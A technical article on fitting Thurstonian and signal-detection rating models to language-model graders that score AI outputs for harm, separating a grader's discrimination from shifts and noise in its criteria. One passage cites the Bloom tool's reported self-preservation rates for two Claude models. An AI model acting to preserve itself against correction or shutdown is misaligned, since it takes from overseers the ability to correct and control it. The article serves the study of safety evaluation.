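# Thurstonian rating-scale models for language-model graders: separating discrimination from criterion shifts in safety ratings

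## Ratings, criteria and language-model graders

Thurstonian rating-scale models describe statistically how a judge sorts things into ordered categories, such as grades from 1 to 5. They are named after the American psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in 1927 that the same thing makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it. A rating depends both on how far apart the judge's impressions of different things are and on where on the scale of impressions one rating ends and the next begins. The models separate these two quantities. Psychologists first used this kind of analysis on people judging weights, loudness and handwriting. In AI safety testing, the judge is now often a language model that rates text for harm, and developers publish figures based on its ratings.

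### From a text to a rate

In a typical safety evaluation, a developer sends a model many requests, some of them harmful, and collects the responses. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) compares tools for deciding which responses are harmful: software that searches for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", classifiers trained to detect harm, and general-purpose language models given a written prompt. A language model used this way is a grader, though many papers call it a judge.

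The grader's prompt contains the text to be rated and a rating scale, and these scales vary considerably. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reproduces one prompt with a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, scored to one decimal place, and another with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) uses a three-point scale for requests: 0 for benign, 0.5 for a request that could serve good or bad ends, and 1 for malicious. *PluriHarms* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100 with an example at each end (a question about the weather in Seattle at 0, a request for help with child trafficking at 100).

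The rating that comes back is a sample. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software turns the logits into probabilities and draws one token. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, gives the standard formula, in which ℓ is a token's logit and T is a setting called temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/T)}$$

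If the token "7" has a logit one unit higher than "6" and all other tokens have negligible probability, the grader returns 7 in 73% of runs at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the grader returns 7 on essentially every run. *PluriHarms* used that setting for its two grading models. When the prompt asks for an explanation before the score, sampling also varies the explanation, which can change the score.

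To produce most published figures, researchers also apply a cutoff to the ratings. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from the AI company Anthropic in which a grader scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the tested model showed some behavior. Its main figure, the elicitation rate, is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more, so a transcript rated 6 counts the same as one rated 1. With that cutoff, Anthropic reported a self-preservation rate of 0.85 for its model Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.5. A coarse scale can also leave many items tied at the cutoff. This could happen in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), where a small open model scored training documents from 0 to 5 so that the researchers could remove the worst.

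OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives the share of responses that OpenAI's policies allow. It warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable because policies, graders and datasets change over time. If the measured rate of harmful outputs falls after a change of grader, one would still like to know whether the new grader is better at recognizing harm or only has a higher threshold for calling an output harmful.

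### Impressions and the criteria that divide them

In *Psychophysical Analysis* (1927), Thurstone proposed that when a judge sees the same stimulus many times, such as a gray patch or a handwriting specimen, the judge's inner response fluctuates around a most common value. He chose the neutral name "discriminal process" for this response to avoid saying whether it was mental or physiological. "Impression" is plainer, and Thurstone himself described the scale as one of "appearances or impressions".

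Three features of Thurstone's account carry over to harm ratings. First, the scale needs no physical counterpart. People can say which of two handwriting specimens is more excellent, even though no instrument can measure excellence. Second, the fluctuations in people's impressions usually follow a normal curve, which Thurstone treated as an assumption to be checked against data. Third, the scale has no natural unit, so the standard deviation of one stimulus's impressions serves as the unit. Thurstone also expected impressions to vary more for some stimuli than for others, such as a beautiful specimen in an unfamiliar script. A harm grader's impressions may similarly vary more for a novel with a bomb-maker in it.

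Thurstone's 1927 paper dealt with comparisons, in which a judge says which of two things has more of some quality. To give a rating, the judge has to turn a single impression into a category, so later theorists added criteria, which are the points on the scale that separate adjacent ratings. In Kornbrot's account of category judgment models, with n stimuli and m categories, n − 1 parameters describe how easily the judge tells neighboring stimuli apart, and another m − 1 describe where the judge divides the scale. A 1-to-10 scale thus has nine criteria. If s is the impression on one trial and c₁ < c₂ < … < c₉ are the criteria, the rating is 1 when s lies below c₁, 2 when it lies between c₁ and c₂, and so on up to 10. *Bloom*'s elicitation rate depends only on the criterion between 6 and 7, whereas an average score depends on all nine.

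*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies nearly the same model to language-model graders, with a logistic curve in place of Thurstone's normal one, which makes little practical difference. The grader's integer shows only the band into which its impression fell, and each wording of the prompt has its own set of thresholds. In any such model, adding the same constant to every impression and every criterion leaves all the ratings unchanged. Ratings alone therefore identify criterion shifts only relative to the impressions, and cannot distinguish a prompt that makes every text seem half a unit less harmful from one that raises every criterion by half a unit.

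### Hits, false alarms and a worked example

With a single cut and texts whose true status is known, the analysis reduces to two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of harmful texts that the grader flags, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychophysics that deals with such decisions, converts them into a measure of discrimination and a measure of criterion location. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, state the formulas for language models:

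$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The first quantity, d' (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of harmful and harmless text, in standard deviations. The second is the criterion's position relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a positive value means a bias against flagging.

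Suppose a grader's impressions have a mean of 0 for harmless texts and 1.5 for harmful texts, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the criterion is 0.75, halfway between the means, the grader flags 77% of the harmful texts and 23% of the harmless ones, and z(0.77) − z(0.23) gives a d' of 1.5. If a developer then rewords the prompt and the criterion moves to 1.25, hits fall to 60% and false alarms to 11%. Because the impressions have not changed, d' is still 1.5. But if 30% of the texts are harmful, the share of all texts flagged drops from 39% to 25%.

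Anyone who saw only the drop could explain it in at least two other ways, and the arithmetic works equally well for each:

| What changed | Harmful share | Hits | False alarms | d' | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Criterion moves from 0.75 to 1.25 | 30% | 60% | 11% | 1.5 | 25% |
| Mean impression of harmful text falls from 1.5 to 0.27 | 30% | 32% | 23% | 0.27 | 25% |
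| Tested model produces less harmful text | 5% | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 25% |

In the third row, the grader has nearly lost the ability to recognize harm. In the last row, the grader is unchanged and the tested model has become far safer. We can distinguish these cases using hit and false-alarm rates, but not using the flag rate alone. Measuring hit and false-alarm rates requires a set of texts that someone has labeled independently of the grader.

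Overall accuracy is not much better than the flag rate at separating discrimination from criterion. On When2Call, a benchmark of whether a model should use an external tool, Dong and colleagues report almost the same balanced accuracy for two models, with 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. But gemma-2-9b seldom uses the tool, even when it is required, while Phi-3.5-mini uses it most of the time, often without need. Their criteria lie on opposite sides of the midpoint. Correlation with human ratings can also miss a criterion shift. Gupta and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.86 between Claude Opus 4.1's scores and human scores on 40 transcripts. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the scores, so a grader could rate nearly everything two points too low and still correlate well with humans, while its elicitation rate fell sharply.

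As Dong and colleagues point out, a criterion c estimated from yes-or-no labels depends on the benchmark's mix of examples. Replacing the harmful texts with more extreme ones moves up the midpoint from which c is measured, so c changes even if the grader would flag exactly the same texts as before. Comparisons between two prompts are therefore safest on one fixed set of texts.

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves along the whole scale gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A criterion shift moves the grader along its curve, while a change in discrimination puts it on a different curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text produces a higher impression than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for a grader that is guessing and about 0.86 in the example. Rating scales are useful here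 because each boundary between ratings acts as a criterion and gives one point on the curve, so a 1-to-10 grader yields nine points from a single run.

Those points also let the analyst check whether the two spreads are equal, as d' assumes. If they are, the points should fall on a straight line with slope 1 when plotted as z-scores. Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 conditions of a study in which three language models answered factual questions, which means the "signal" impressions had the wider spread. If harm graders behave similarly, a single d' will depend somewhat on the criterion used to compute it, and the analyst should fit the two spreads separately.

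### A criterion that moves and a criterion that wobbles

So far the criterion has been fixed within each condition. A criterion shift is a change in its average position between conditions, such as two prompts or two versions of the grader. Criterion noise is random variation in its position from trial to trial within a condition. For example, a strict teacher and a lenient one differ by a criterion shift, while a teacher whose standard drifts up and down over an afternoon of marking has criterion noise.

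If the criterion varies around 0.75 with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the impressions, hits fall from 77% to 70% and false alarms rise from 23% to 30%. The usual formula then gives a d' of 1.06 instead of 1.5, although the impressions of harmful and harmless text are as far apart as before. An analyst who assumes a steady criterion will therefore mistake criterion noise for poor discrimination.

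When Gupta and colleagues had graders score the same transcripts five times each, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, but GPT-5's scores varied widely. That variation could come from the grader's impression of the transcript, from its criteria or from token sampling. Changing the temperature doesn't cleanly isolate any one of these sources, since raising it changed both AUC and the criterion in Cacioli's experiment.

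The word "criteria" is confusing in this literature because most papers on graders use it for the questions or attributes in a rubric, rather than in the signal-detection sense. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses it this way when it describes "updated grading criteria" under which partial help toward a harmful end counts as harmful. "Rubric items" is a clearer term for criteria of this kind. A new rubric may well cause a criterion shift in the signal-detection sense, but it may also change what the grader is measuring.

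"Severity" is even more confusing. In everyday use, and in the same system card, it means how bad an incident or a jailbreak is. For a text, "harm level" is clearer. In the Rasch tradition of test theory, severity describes the grader, and a severe examiner gives fewer high marks. On a scale where high means harmful, a severe grader therefore finds less harm, while a safety team would expect a strict grader to find more. "Grader offset", a single number that shifts all of a grader's criteria together, avoids the confusion. "Conservative" also has opposite meanings. Signal detection theorists use it for a judge who is reluctant to say yes, while Anthropic calls its grading of harmful requests "deliberately conservative" because it readily flags borderline responses.

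Rosner and Kochanski (2009) note in *The Law of Categorical Judgment (Corrected)* that the standard signal detection model assumes that criteria have no variance, an assumption researchers have often challenged. An older Thurstonian model lets criteria vary, but its equation can produce negative probabilities. Their corrected version also lets criteria vary and includes the standard model as a special case. Which of these models, if any, describes a language-model grader whose criteria may be random?

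## The Law of Categorical Judgment, its error and its correction

The Law of Categorical Judgment is the older Thurstonian model with variable criteria. Warren Torgerson set out its standard equation in a 1958 textbook on scaling, and psychologists relied on it for half a century, until Rosner and Kochanski showed in 2009 that it was wrong. The equation does not account for criteria falling out of order. If the criteria on a harm scale vary independently, the one between "harmless" and "borderline" will sometimes land above the one between "borderline" and "harmful". A correct equation must include a decision rule, meaning an assumption about how the judge picks a rating when this happens.

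### A rating as a comparison with a criterion

Torgerson's equation derives from Thurstone's equation for comparisons in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone's equation includes a term, r, for any correlation between the two impressions within one judgment. When r is zero, the difference between the impressions follows a normal curve whose variance is the sum of their variances. This curve determines how often one stimulus will seem greater than the other.

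To get from comparisons to ratings, Torgerson put a criterion in place of the second stimulus. Let μₛ and σₛ be the mean and standard deviation of the impressions that a text produces, and let μᵢ and σᵢ be those of criterion cᵢ. If a rating of i or lower simply means that the impression fell below cᵢ, then

$$P(R \le i) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i - \mu_s}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_i^2}}\right), \qquad P(R = i) = P(R \le i) - P(R \le i-1)$$

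where Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal curve to the left of x, so that Φ undoes z.

This is correct for a grader that only answers "safe" or "unsafe", because there is one criterion and its noise adds to the noise in the impression. The earlier example of a wobbling criterion follows the same formula, with d' falling from 1.5 to 1.5/√(1 + 1) = 1.06. The errors begin when a scale has a second criterion.

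### How a probability can fall below zero

Take a three-point scale on which 1 is harmless, 2 borderline and 3 harmful. A text produces impressions with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The lower criterion always sits at exactly 1. The upper one has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1. Torgerson's equation gives

$$P(R \le 1) = \Phi(1) = 0.841, \qquad P(R \le 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 0.802$$

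The probability of the middle rating is therefore 0.802 − 0.841 = −0.039. The top rating gets 0.198, and the three numbers add up to 1, so checking the total would not catch the negative probability.

The two means are in the right order here, since 1.2 is more than 1. But the upper criterion varies so much that on 42% of trials it lands below the lower one. The subtraction assumes that this never happens. An impression below c₁ is supposed to be below c₂ as well, so that taking away the first group from the second leaves only the impressions between them. When the criteria can cross, the subtraction leaves something else:

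$$P(s < c_2) - P(s < c_1) = P(c_1 < s < c_2) - P(c_2 < s < c_1)$$

The first term on the right is the
probability Torgerson wanted, that the impression falls between two criteria in their proper order. The second is the probability that it falls between them when their order is reversed. In the example these are 0.062 and 0.101, so the difference is −0.039, which is impossible for a probability.

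The example is ordinary except that one criterion is noisier than the other. Whenever two adjacent criteria differ in noise, the equation gives a negative probability for some range of harm levels. With the two criteria above, it gives one for every text whose mean impression is below about 0.52. A grader with a firm idea of what counts as harmless and a vague idea of what separates borderline from harmful would have criteria like these.

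If all criteria are equally noisy, the equation never gives a negative probability, but it can still be badly wrong, and checking only for negative values would miss the error. Suppose the criteria have means of −0.5 and 0.5, the impression has a mean of 0, and all three have a standard deviation of 1. The equation gives probabilities of 36%, 28% and 36% for the three ratings. But the criteria are out of order on 24% of trials, and under the decision rule in the corrected law the middle rating has a probability of 43%.

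Noise in the criteria makes Torgerson's equation fail only if it causes them to cross. If all of a grader's criteria shift together by the same amount from one trial to the next, they stay in order and the equation is exact. A model could also enforce the order by sampling the lowest criterion and then adding a positive random gap to reach each higher one. Not every criterion would then be normally distributed, but subtracting adjacent cumulative probabilities would give valid category probabilities.

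### The corrected equation

Rosner and Kochanski kept the independent, normally distributed criteria and changed the equation. Only the criterion means have to be in ascending order, while the sampled positions can fall anywhere. The equation depends on a decision rule, now known as Rule 1. *Categorical Judgment with a Variable Decision Rule* (Rosner and Kochanski, 2016) states it in terms of the differences cₖ − s between each sampled criterion and the impression. The rating is k if cₖ − s is the smallest positive difference, and the highest on the scale if every difference is negative. The judge moves up the scale from the impression and gives the number of the first criterion reached. Thurstone taught this rule in 1947 lectures that one of the two men attended.

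The equation can be built up from the inside. Suppose that on some trial the impression is s and that criterion cᵢ lies above it. The rating is i unless some other criterion is closer. Another criterion cⱼ gets in the way only if it lands between s and cᵢ, and the probability of that is the area under its density between those two points:

$$\int_s^{c_i} \varphi(c_j; \mu_j, \sigma_j)\, dc_j$$

Here φ(x; μ, σ) is the normal density with mean μ and standard deviation σ. One minus this area is the chance that cⱼ falls outside the gap, either below the impression or above cᵢ. Because the criteria are independent, the chance that all the others fall outside the gap is the product of these terms.

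That product applies to one particular impression and one particular position of cᵢ. Averaging over all impressions below cᵢ gives the middle integral, and averaging over all positions of cᵢ gives the outer one:

$$P(R = i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(c_i; \mu_i, \sigma_i) \int_{-\infty}^{c_i} \varphi(s; \mu_s, \sigma_s) \prod_{j \ne i} \left[ 1 - \int_s^{c_i} \varphi(c_j; \mu_j, \sigma_j)\, dc_j \right] ds\, dc_i$$

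This holds for every rating except the highest, m, which the judge gives when all m − 1 criteria lie below the impression:

$$P(R = m) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(s; \mu_s, \sigma_s) \prod_{j=1}^{m-1} \Phi\!\left(\frac{s - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right) ds$$

The rating probabilities can no longer be negative, and they must add up to 1, because each combination of an impression and a set of criteria leads to exactly one rating.

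The original papers contain two slips in presenting the equation. *Bootstrap Markov chain Monte Carlo and optimal solutions* (Kochanski and Rosner, 2010) prints it with cᵢ as the upper limit inside the product, as above, but describes it in words using the differences s − c, which is the wrong way round for that equation. The 2016 paper words the rule correctly but prints cⱼ as the upper limit, apparently a misprint, since cⱼ is the variable of integration. It also puts the integral over s on the outside, which makes the equation easier to compute without changing the result.

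The corrected law can be worked out almost by hand for the example in which Torgerson's equation failed. The lower criterion is always at 1. A rating of 1 requires an impression below 1, which has a probability of 0.841, and an upper criterion that does not fall between the impression and 1. The upper criterion is above 1 with a probability of 0.579 wherever the impression is, so that case contributes 0.841 × 0.579 = 0.487. The case where the upper criterion is below the impression contributes 0.101, for a total of 0.588. The top rating requires an impression above both criteria, which has a probability of 0.097. The middle rating gets the remaining 0.315, where Torgerson's equation gave a negative probability.

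The old equation also gave the top rating a probability of 0.198, about twice the corrected figure, because it counted every impression above c₂ as a 3, including those below c₁, which Rule 1 rates as 1.

### Three rules for criteria out of order

It is debatable whether a text should count as harmless, as it does under Rule 1, when its impression is above the line for "harmful" but below the line for "borderline". Klauer and Kellen (2012), in *The law of categorical judgment (corrected) extended*, pointed out that the judge could follow other rules, and that the choice of rule affects the data.

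Under their Rule 2, the mirror image of Rule 1, the judge looks down the scale from the impression. If s − cₖ is the smallest positive difference, the rating is k + 1, and if all criteria lie above the impression, the rating is 1. Under Rule 3, the judge uses the nearest criterion in either direction. If that criterion is cₖ, the rating is k when the impression lies below it and k + 1 when above it.

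With two criteria there are only six possible orders, and the rules agree whenever c₁ is below c₂:

| Order, from low to high | Rule 1 (nearest above) | Rule 2 (nearest below) | Rule 3 (nearest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, c₁, c₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c₁, s, c₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| c₁, c₂, s | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| s, c₂, c₁ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| c₂, s, c₁ | 1 | 3 | 1 if c₁ is nearer, 3 if c₂ is nearer |
| c₂, c₁, s | 3 | 2 | 2 |

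Suppose the impression is 0.82, c₁ is 0.9 and c₂ is 0.7. Only c₁ is above the impression, so Rule 1 gives a rating of 1. Only c₂ is below it, so Rule 2 gives a rating of 3. Rule 3 compares the distances, which are 0.08 to c₁ and 0.12 to c₂, and also gives a 1. If the impression were 0.78, c₂ would be nearer and Rule 3 would give a 3. With the same impression and criteria, a grader could therefore call a text harmless or harmful depending on which rule it follows, and rating scales don't specify the rule.

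Each rule has its own equation. Rule 2 needs the criteria to stay out of the gap just below the impression:

$$P(R = i+1) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(s) \int_{-\infty}^{s} \varphi(c_i) \prod_{j \ne i} \left[ 1 - \int_{c_i}^{s} \varphi(c_j)\, dc_j \right] dc_i\, ds$$

The means and standard deviations are the same as before and are left out to save space. Under Rule 3, the other criteria have to stay out of a gap on both sides of the impression. If cᵢ lies above s, the point equally far below s is 2s − cᵢ, so the gap runs from 2s − cᵢ to cᵢ. A middle rating can now arise in two ways, with the nearest criterion above the impression or below it, and the equation adds them:

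$$P(R = i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(s) \Bigg\{ \int_{s}^{\infty} \varphi(c_i) \prod_{j \ne i} \left[ 1 - \int_{2s - c_i}^{c_i} \varphi(c_j)\, dc_j \right] dc_i + \int_{-\infty}^{s} \varphi(c_{i-1}) \prod_{j \ne i-1} \left[ 1 - \int_{c_{i-1}}^{2s - c_{i-1}} \varphi(c_j)\, dc_j \right] dc_{i-1} \Bigg\}\, ds$$

The lowest rating uses only the first of the two inner integrals and the highest rating only the second.

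Applied to the text from the first example, the rules give quite different results:

| | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torgerson's equation | 0.841 | −0.039 | 0.198 |
| Corrected law, Rule 1 | 0.588 | 0.315 | 0.097 |
| Corrected law, Rule 2 | 0.740 | 0.128 | 0.131 |
| Corrected law, Rule 3 | 0.534 | 0.381 | 0.085 |

### The bias in each rule

Klauer and Kellen's main objection to Rule 1 was that it favors high ratings. They imagined an experiment with evenly spaced stimuli, evenly spaced criteria centered on the middle stimulus, and the same variance everywhere. Because this setup is symmetric, the ratings should be too, with the lowest stimulus getting a 1 as often as the highest gets the top rating. Rule 1 instead skews the ratings high, Rule 2 skews them low, and Rule 3 keeps them symmetric.

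The table of orders shows the cause. Under Rule 1, an impression above all the criteria always gets the top rating, whatever order they are in. An impression below all of them gets the number of the lowest criterion, which may not be c₁. Take the symmetric three-point scale from before, with criterion means of −0.5 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 1. The criteria swap on 24% of trials, so a text so harmless that its impression practically always lies below both would still be rated 2 (borderline) on 24% of trials. A text equally far above them would get a 3 practically every time. Rule 2 reverses this, so the obviously harmful text gets a 2 on 24% of trials.

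The effect is smaller for a text in the middle of that scale. With impressions centered on 0, Rule 1 gives the three ratings with probabilities of 27%, 43% and 30%, Rule 2 with 30%, 43% and 27%, and Rule 3 with 24%, 52% and 24%. Rule 3 removes the asymmetry but puts more ratings in the middle, because when two criteria are swapped, it always gives a 2 to an impression above or below both.

It is still unclear which rule is right, because a judge's actual procedure might well lack the symmetry that is attractive in a model. *Separating Decision and Encoding Noise in Signal Detection Tasks* (Cabrera, Lu and Dosher, 2015) found that Rule 1 fitted better than the symmetric rule in a small experiment on people. Its simulations also showed that fitting the wrong rule can distort the estimates of noise.

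Under all three rules, once criteria can cross, the share of texts rated 7 or more on a 10-point scale depends on all nine criteria, not just the one between 6 and 7. Cabrera and colleagues explain that the usual reading of the ROC curve then fails, because a point on it no longer describes a single criterion.

In one of their examples, a three-point scale has criteria at the mean impressions of harmless and harmful texts, which are one standard deviation apart. At first neither criterion has any noise, and half of the harmful texts get a 3. Then only the lower criterion becomes as noisy as the impressions. Under Rule 1, the lower criterion now sometimes lands above an impression that exceeds the upper criterion, and the rating drops from 3 to 1. By the equations, the share of texts rated 3 falls from 50% to 47% for harmful texts and from 16% to 15% for harmless ones. An analyst who assumed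 fixed criteria would conclude that the upper criterion had risen slightly, although it had not moved.

### Mixing the rules

Klauer and Kellen noted that people could switch between rules at random, which makes the number of possible procedures infinite. They advised researchers to check whether their conclusions hold under different rules, but nobody can check infinitely many procedures one by one.

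Rosner and Kochanski's answer in 2016 was to estimate the mixture. In their variable decision rule model, the judge picks Rule 1, 2 or 3 on each trial with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, which add up to 1. If P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the tables of rating probabilities that the three rules produce from the same impressions and criteria, the prediction is

$$P = p_1 P_1 + p_2 P_2 + p_3 P_3$$

The computer fits these probabilities together with the means and standard deviations. Setting some of the probabilities to zero gives simpler models, three with one rule and three with two. Including the full mixture, there are seven classes of model.

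Rules 1 and 2 have opposite biases, so using each half the time should give symmetric results, as Rule 3 does. Rosner and Kochanski compared this even mixture with Rule 3 for ten sets of parameters, each with five stimuli and ten ratings, and found similar but not identical results. In about a fifth of the comparisons, the most common rating was different, and in another fifth its probability differed by at least 0.04. They kept Rule 3 but warned that data would rarely distinguish it from the even mixture. The gap is larger on the symmetric three-point scale than in most of their comparisons. The even mixture gives the middle rating a probability of 43%, while Rule 3 gives it 52%.

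They also wrote that the mixture should cover all reasonable procedures based on independent normal criteria. That claim seems too strong. Under Rules 1 to 3, the judge compares the impression with every criterion at once, but Cabrera and colleagues also describe sequential rules, in which the judge takes the criteria in turn. For instance, someone using a scale with an even number of ratings might first decide between yes and no, then decide how confident to be.

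A grader whose prompt lists the ratings from lowest to highest might naturally use a different sequential rule, starting at the bottom and stopping at the first criterion above its impression. When the criteria have swapped, this grader returns a 1 if both lie above the impression, because it stops at c₁, and a 3 if both lie below, because it passes them. Among the three rules, only Rule 2 does the first and only Rule 1 does the second, so no mixture of them can do both every time. For the text in the first example, working up from the bottom would give probabilities of 84%, 6% and 10%, making the middle rating about a fifth as common as under Rule 1. The variable decision rule model is a useful family to fit, but a good fit would therefore not rule out procedures outside it.

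### When one source of noise disappears

The corrected law contains two simpler models, which Kochanski and Rosner treat as opposite extremes. One has no noise in the criteria and the other has none in the impressions.

If the criteria have no noise, each one always sits at its mean, and they can never cross. Suppose an impression lies below cᵢ. It gets a rating of i only if there is no other criterion in between, and since the criteria are in order, this means that it has to lie above cᵢ₋₁. The product in the equation is then 1 for impressions between cᵢ₋₁ and cᵢ and 0 for anything lower. What remains is the area under the impression curve between two adjacent criteria:

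$$P(R = i) = \int_{c_{i-1}}^{c_i} \varphi(s; \mu_s, \sigma_s)\, ds = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c_i - \mu_s}{\sigma_s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{c_{i-1} - \mu_s}{\sigma_s}\right)$$

When every σᵢ is zero, the model is the fixed-criterion model, the standard rating model of signal detection theory. (The 2016 paper says that the product is always 1 in this case, which can't be right, because the formula would then add all the lower ratings to rating i.) Torgerson's equation gives the same result here, so its error does not affect analyses that assumed fixed criteria. The decision rule doesn't matter either, because there is never a conflict to resolve.

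In the fixed-criterion model, the z-score for "rated i or lower" is (cᵢ − μₛ)/σₛ, a linear function of the criterion. The model therefore predicts a straight line when the z-scores for harmful texts are plotted against those for harmless texts. The general law does not make this prediction, and Rosner and Kochanski showed in 2009 that the plot can be curved under the corrected law.

At the other extreme, a text produces exactly the same impression every time and only the criteria vary. The integral over impressions disappears, and s is simply the number μₛ. Under Rule 1, the probability of any rating below the highest is

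$$P(R = i) = \int_{\mu_s}^{\infty} \varphi(c_i; \mu_i, \sigma_i) \prod_{j \ne i} \left[ 1 - \int_{\mu_s}^{c_i} \varphi(c_j; \mu_j, \sigma_j)\, dc_j \right] dc_i$$

Rosner and Kochanski call this complementary signal detection theory. If a grader fit this model, its estimate of each text's harmfulness would never vary, but the criteria it used to turn those estimates into ratings would. Because the criteria can cross, the complementary model needs a decision rule, unlike the fixed-criterion model.

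On the symmetric three-point scale, the criterion means are −0.5 and 0.5. For a text centered on 0, the low, middle and high ratings have probabilities of 31%, 38% and 31% if the impressions have a standard deviation of 1 and the criteria have no noise. If the criteria have a standard deviation of 1 and the impressions have no noise, Rule 1 gives 24%, 55% and 21%. The slight tilt is now toward the low rating, so even the direction of Rule 1's bias depends on the text and on where the noise is. Torgerson's equation gives 31%, 38% and 31% in both cases because it uses only the sum of the two variances.

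## The case for fixed criteria

Most analyses of rating data use the fixed-criterion model, which allows for criterion shifts but not for criterion noise. Because a rating depends only on where the impression lies relative to the criteria, an analyst can count any movement that all the criteria share as noise in the impression without changing the predicted ratings. When the criteria move separately, the fixed-criterion model is an approximation, and the argument for it is that it is much easier to use.

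### One structure under three names

In the fixed-criterion model, the probability of a rating of i or lower is Φ((cᵢ − μₛ)/σₛ). Ordered probit regression, a standard statistical tool, uses the same formula. It sets the standard deviation to 1 and replaces the mean impression with a weighted sum of predictors, η:

$$P(R \le i) = \Phi(c_i - \eta)$$

If the only predictor is whether a text is harmful (1) or harmless (0), its weight is the distance between the two mean impressions, which is d'. Vuorre (2017), in *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package*, fits this regression to a memory experiment in which people rated words from 1 ("sure new") to 6 ("sure old"). For one participant, the estimated criteria were 0.00, 0.39, 0.61, 0.92 and 1.26, and the weight for old words was 1.37. According to the fitted model, this person rates 50% of new words as 1, since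 Φ(0) = 0.50, and 9% of old words as 1, since Φ(0 − 1.37) = 0.09. The same regression on a harm grader's 10-point ratings would estimate d' and all nine criteria at once.

Test theorists use the graded response model, which Samejima published in 1969 for questions with ordered marks:

$$P(R > i) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\alpha(\theta - c_i))}$$

Here θ is the position of a person or text on the scale, and α is the discrimination of the test question. *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* (2019) derives the model from a latent variable and a set of ordered thresholds, which correspond to impressions and criteria. The noise is logistic, with a standard deviation of about 1.81/α, so impressions vary less when α is high. Two texts one unit apart on θ are α/1.81 standard deviations apart, and this distance corresponds to d'. With only two possible responses, the curve has one slope and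 one crossing point, which Dong and colleagues match to d' and the criterion, respectively.

*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) notes that ordered logit, the logistic counterpart of ordered probit, often gives similar estimates and fits, and *Modeling repeated self-reported outcome data* (2021) uses the graded response model with a normal curve. The models differ more in which parameters they usually let vary:

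| Model | Noise | Spread of impressions | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-criterion rating model | Normal | Can differ between harm levels | One set per condition |
| Ordered probit regression | Normal | Same for all texts | One set for all texts |
| Generalized ordered probit | Normal | Same for all texts | Can depend on predictors |
| Graded response model | Usually logistic | Differs between test questions | One set per test question |

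Ordinary ordered probit assumes that a predictor shifts the impression by the same amount relative to every criterion. *The Groupon Effect on Yelp Ratings* (2012) tested this assumption on Yelp star ratings, found that it did not hold, and let the criteria depend on some of the predictors. For a grader, this would allow a new prompt to move the criterion between 6 and 7 without moving the one between 2 and 3. In the graded response model, the analyst can similarly fit either one set of criteria plus a constant for each question or a separate set for each question, as *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan* (2019) shows.

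### Fewer parameters and simpler estimation

With five harm levels and a 10-point scale, the fixed-criterion model has 17 free parameters: five means, five standard deviations and nine criteria, minus two that are fixed to set the scale's zero and unit. The corrected law adds a standard deviation for each criterion, which makes 26. With only two levels, harmful and harmless, the models have 11 and 20 free parameters, but the data contain only 18 independent proportions, nine for each level. The corrected law then has too many parameters to estimate from the data, even before a mixture of decision rules adds two more.

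Fixed criteria also stay in order, so the model can't produce negative probabilities and doesn't need a decision rule for criteria that fall out of order. *What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?* (2019) points out that if two criteria coincide, the rating between them has a probability of zero.

Fixed criteria also make estimation much simpler. To fit the corrected law, Kochanski and Rosner had to write their own search algorithm and integrate numerically for every set of parameters it tried. The algorithm recovered the correct parameters from simulated experiments of practical size, so fitting the corrected law is harder but feasible. A cumulative probit regression takes only a few lines in standard software. *Skewed Score* (2025) offers an open-source package of related regression models for language-model graders. These models can estimate biases, such as a preference for long answers,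 together with differences between graders, though the paper's examples all use simulated data.

Models with fixed criteria are simpler, but they don't always fit the data better. When Rosner and Kochanski reanalyzed other researchers' experiments in 2016, their model with variable criteria explained most of the data better than the classical models did.

### Prompt variants as test questions

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, by Choi, Park and colleagues, applies the graded response model to language-model graders in detail. In an exam, students of different ability answer questions of different difficulty. Choi and colleagues put texts in the place of students and variants of the grading prompt in the place of questions. For variant p and text j, with the criteria written as c, their equation is

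$$P(R_{pj} > i) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\alpha_p(\theta_j - c_{pi}))}$$

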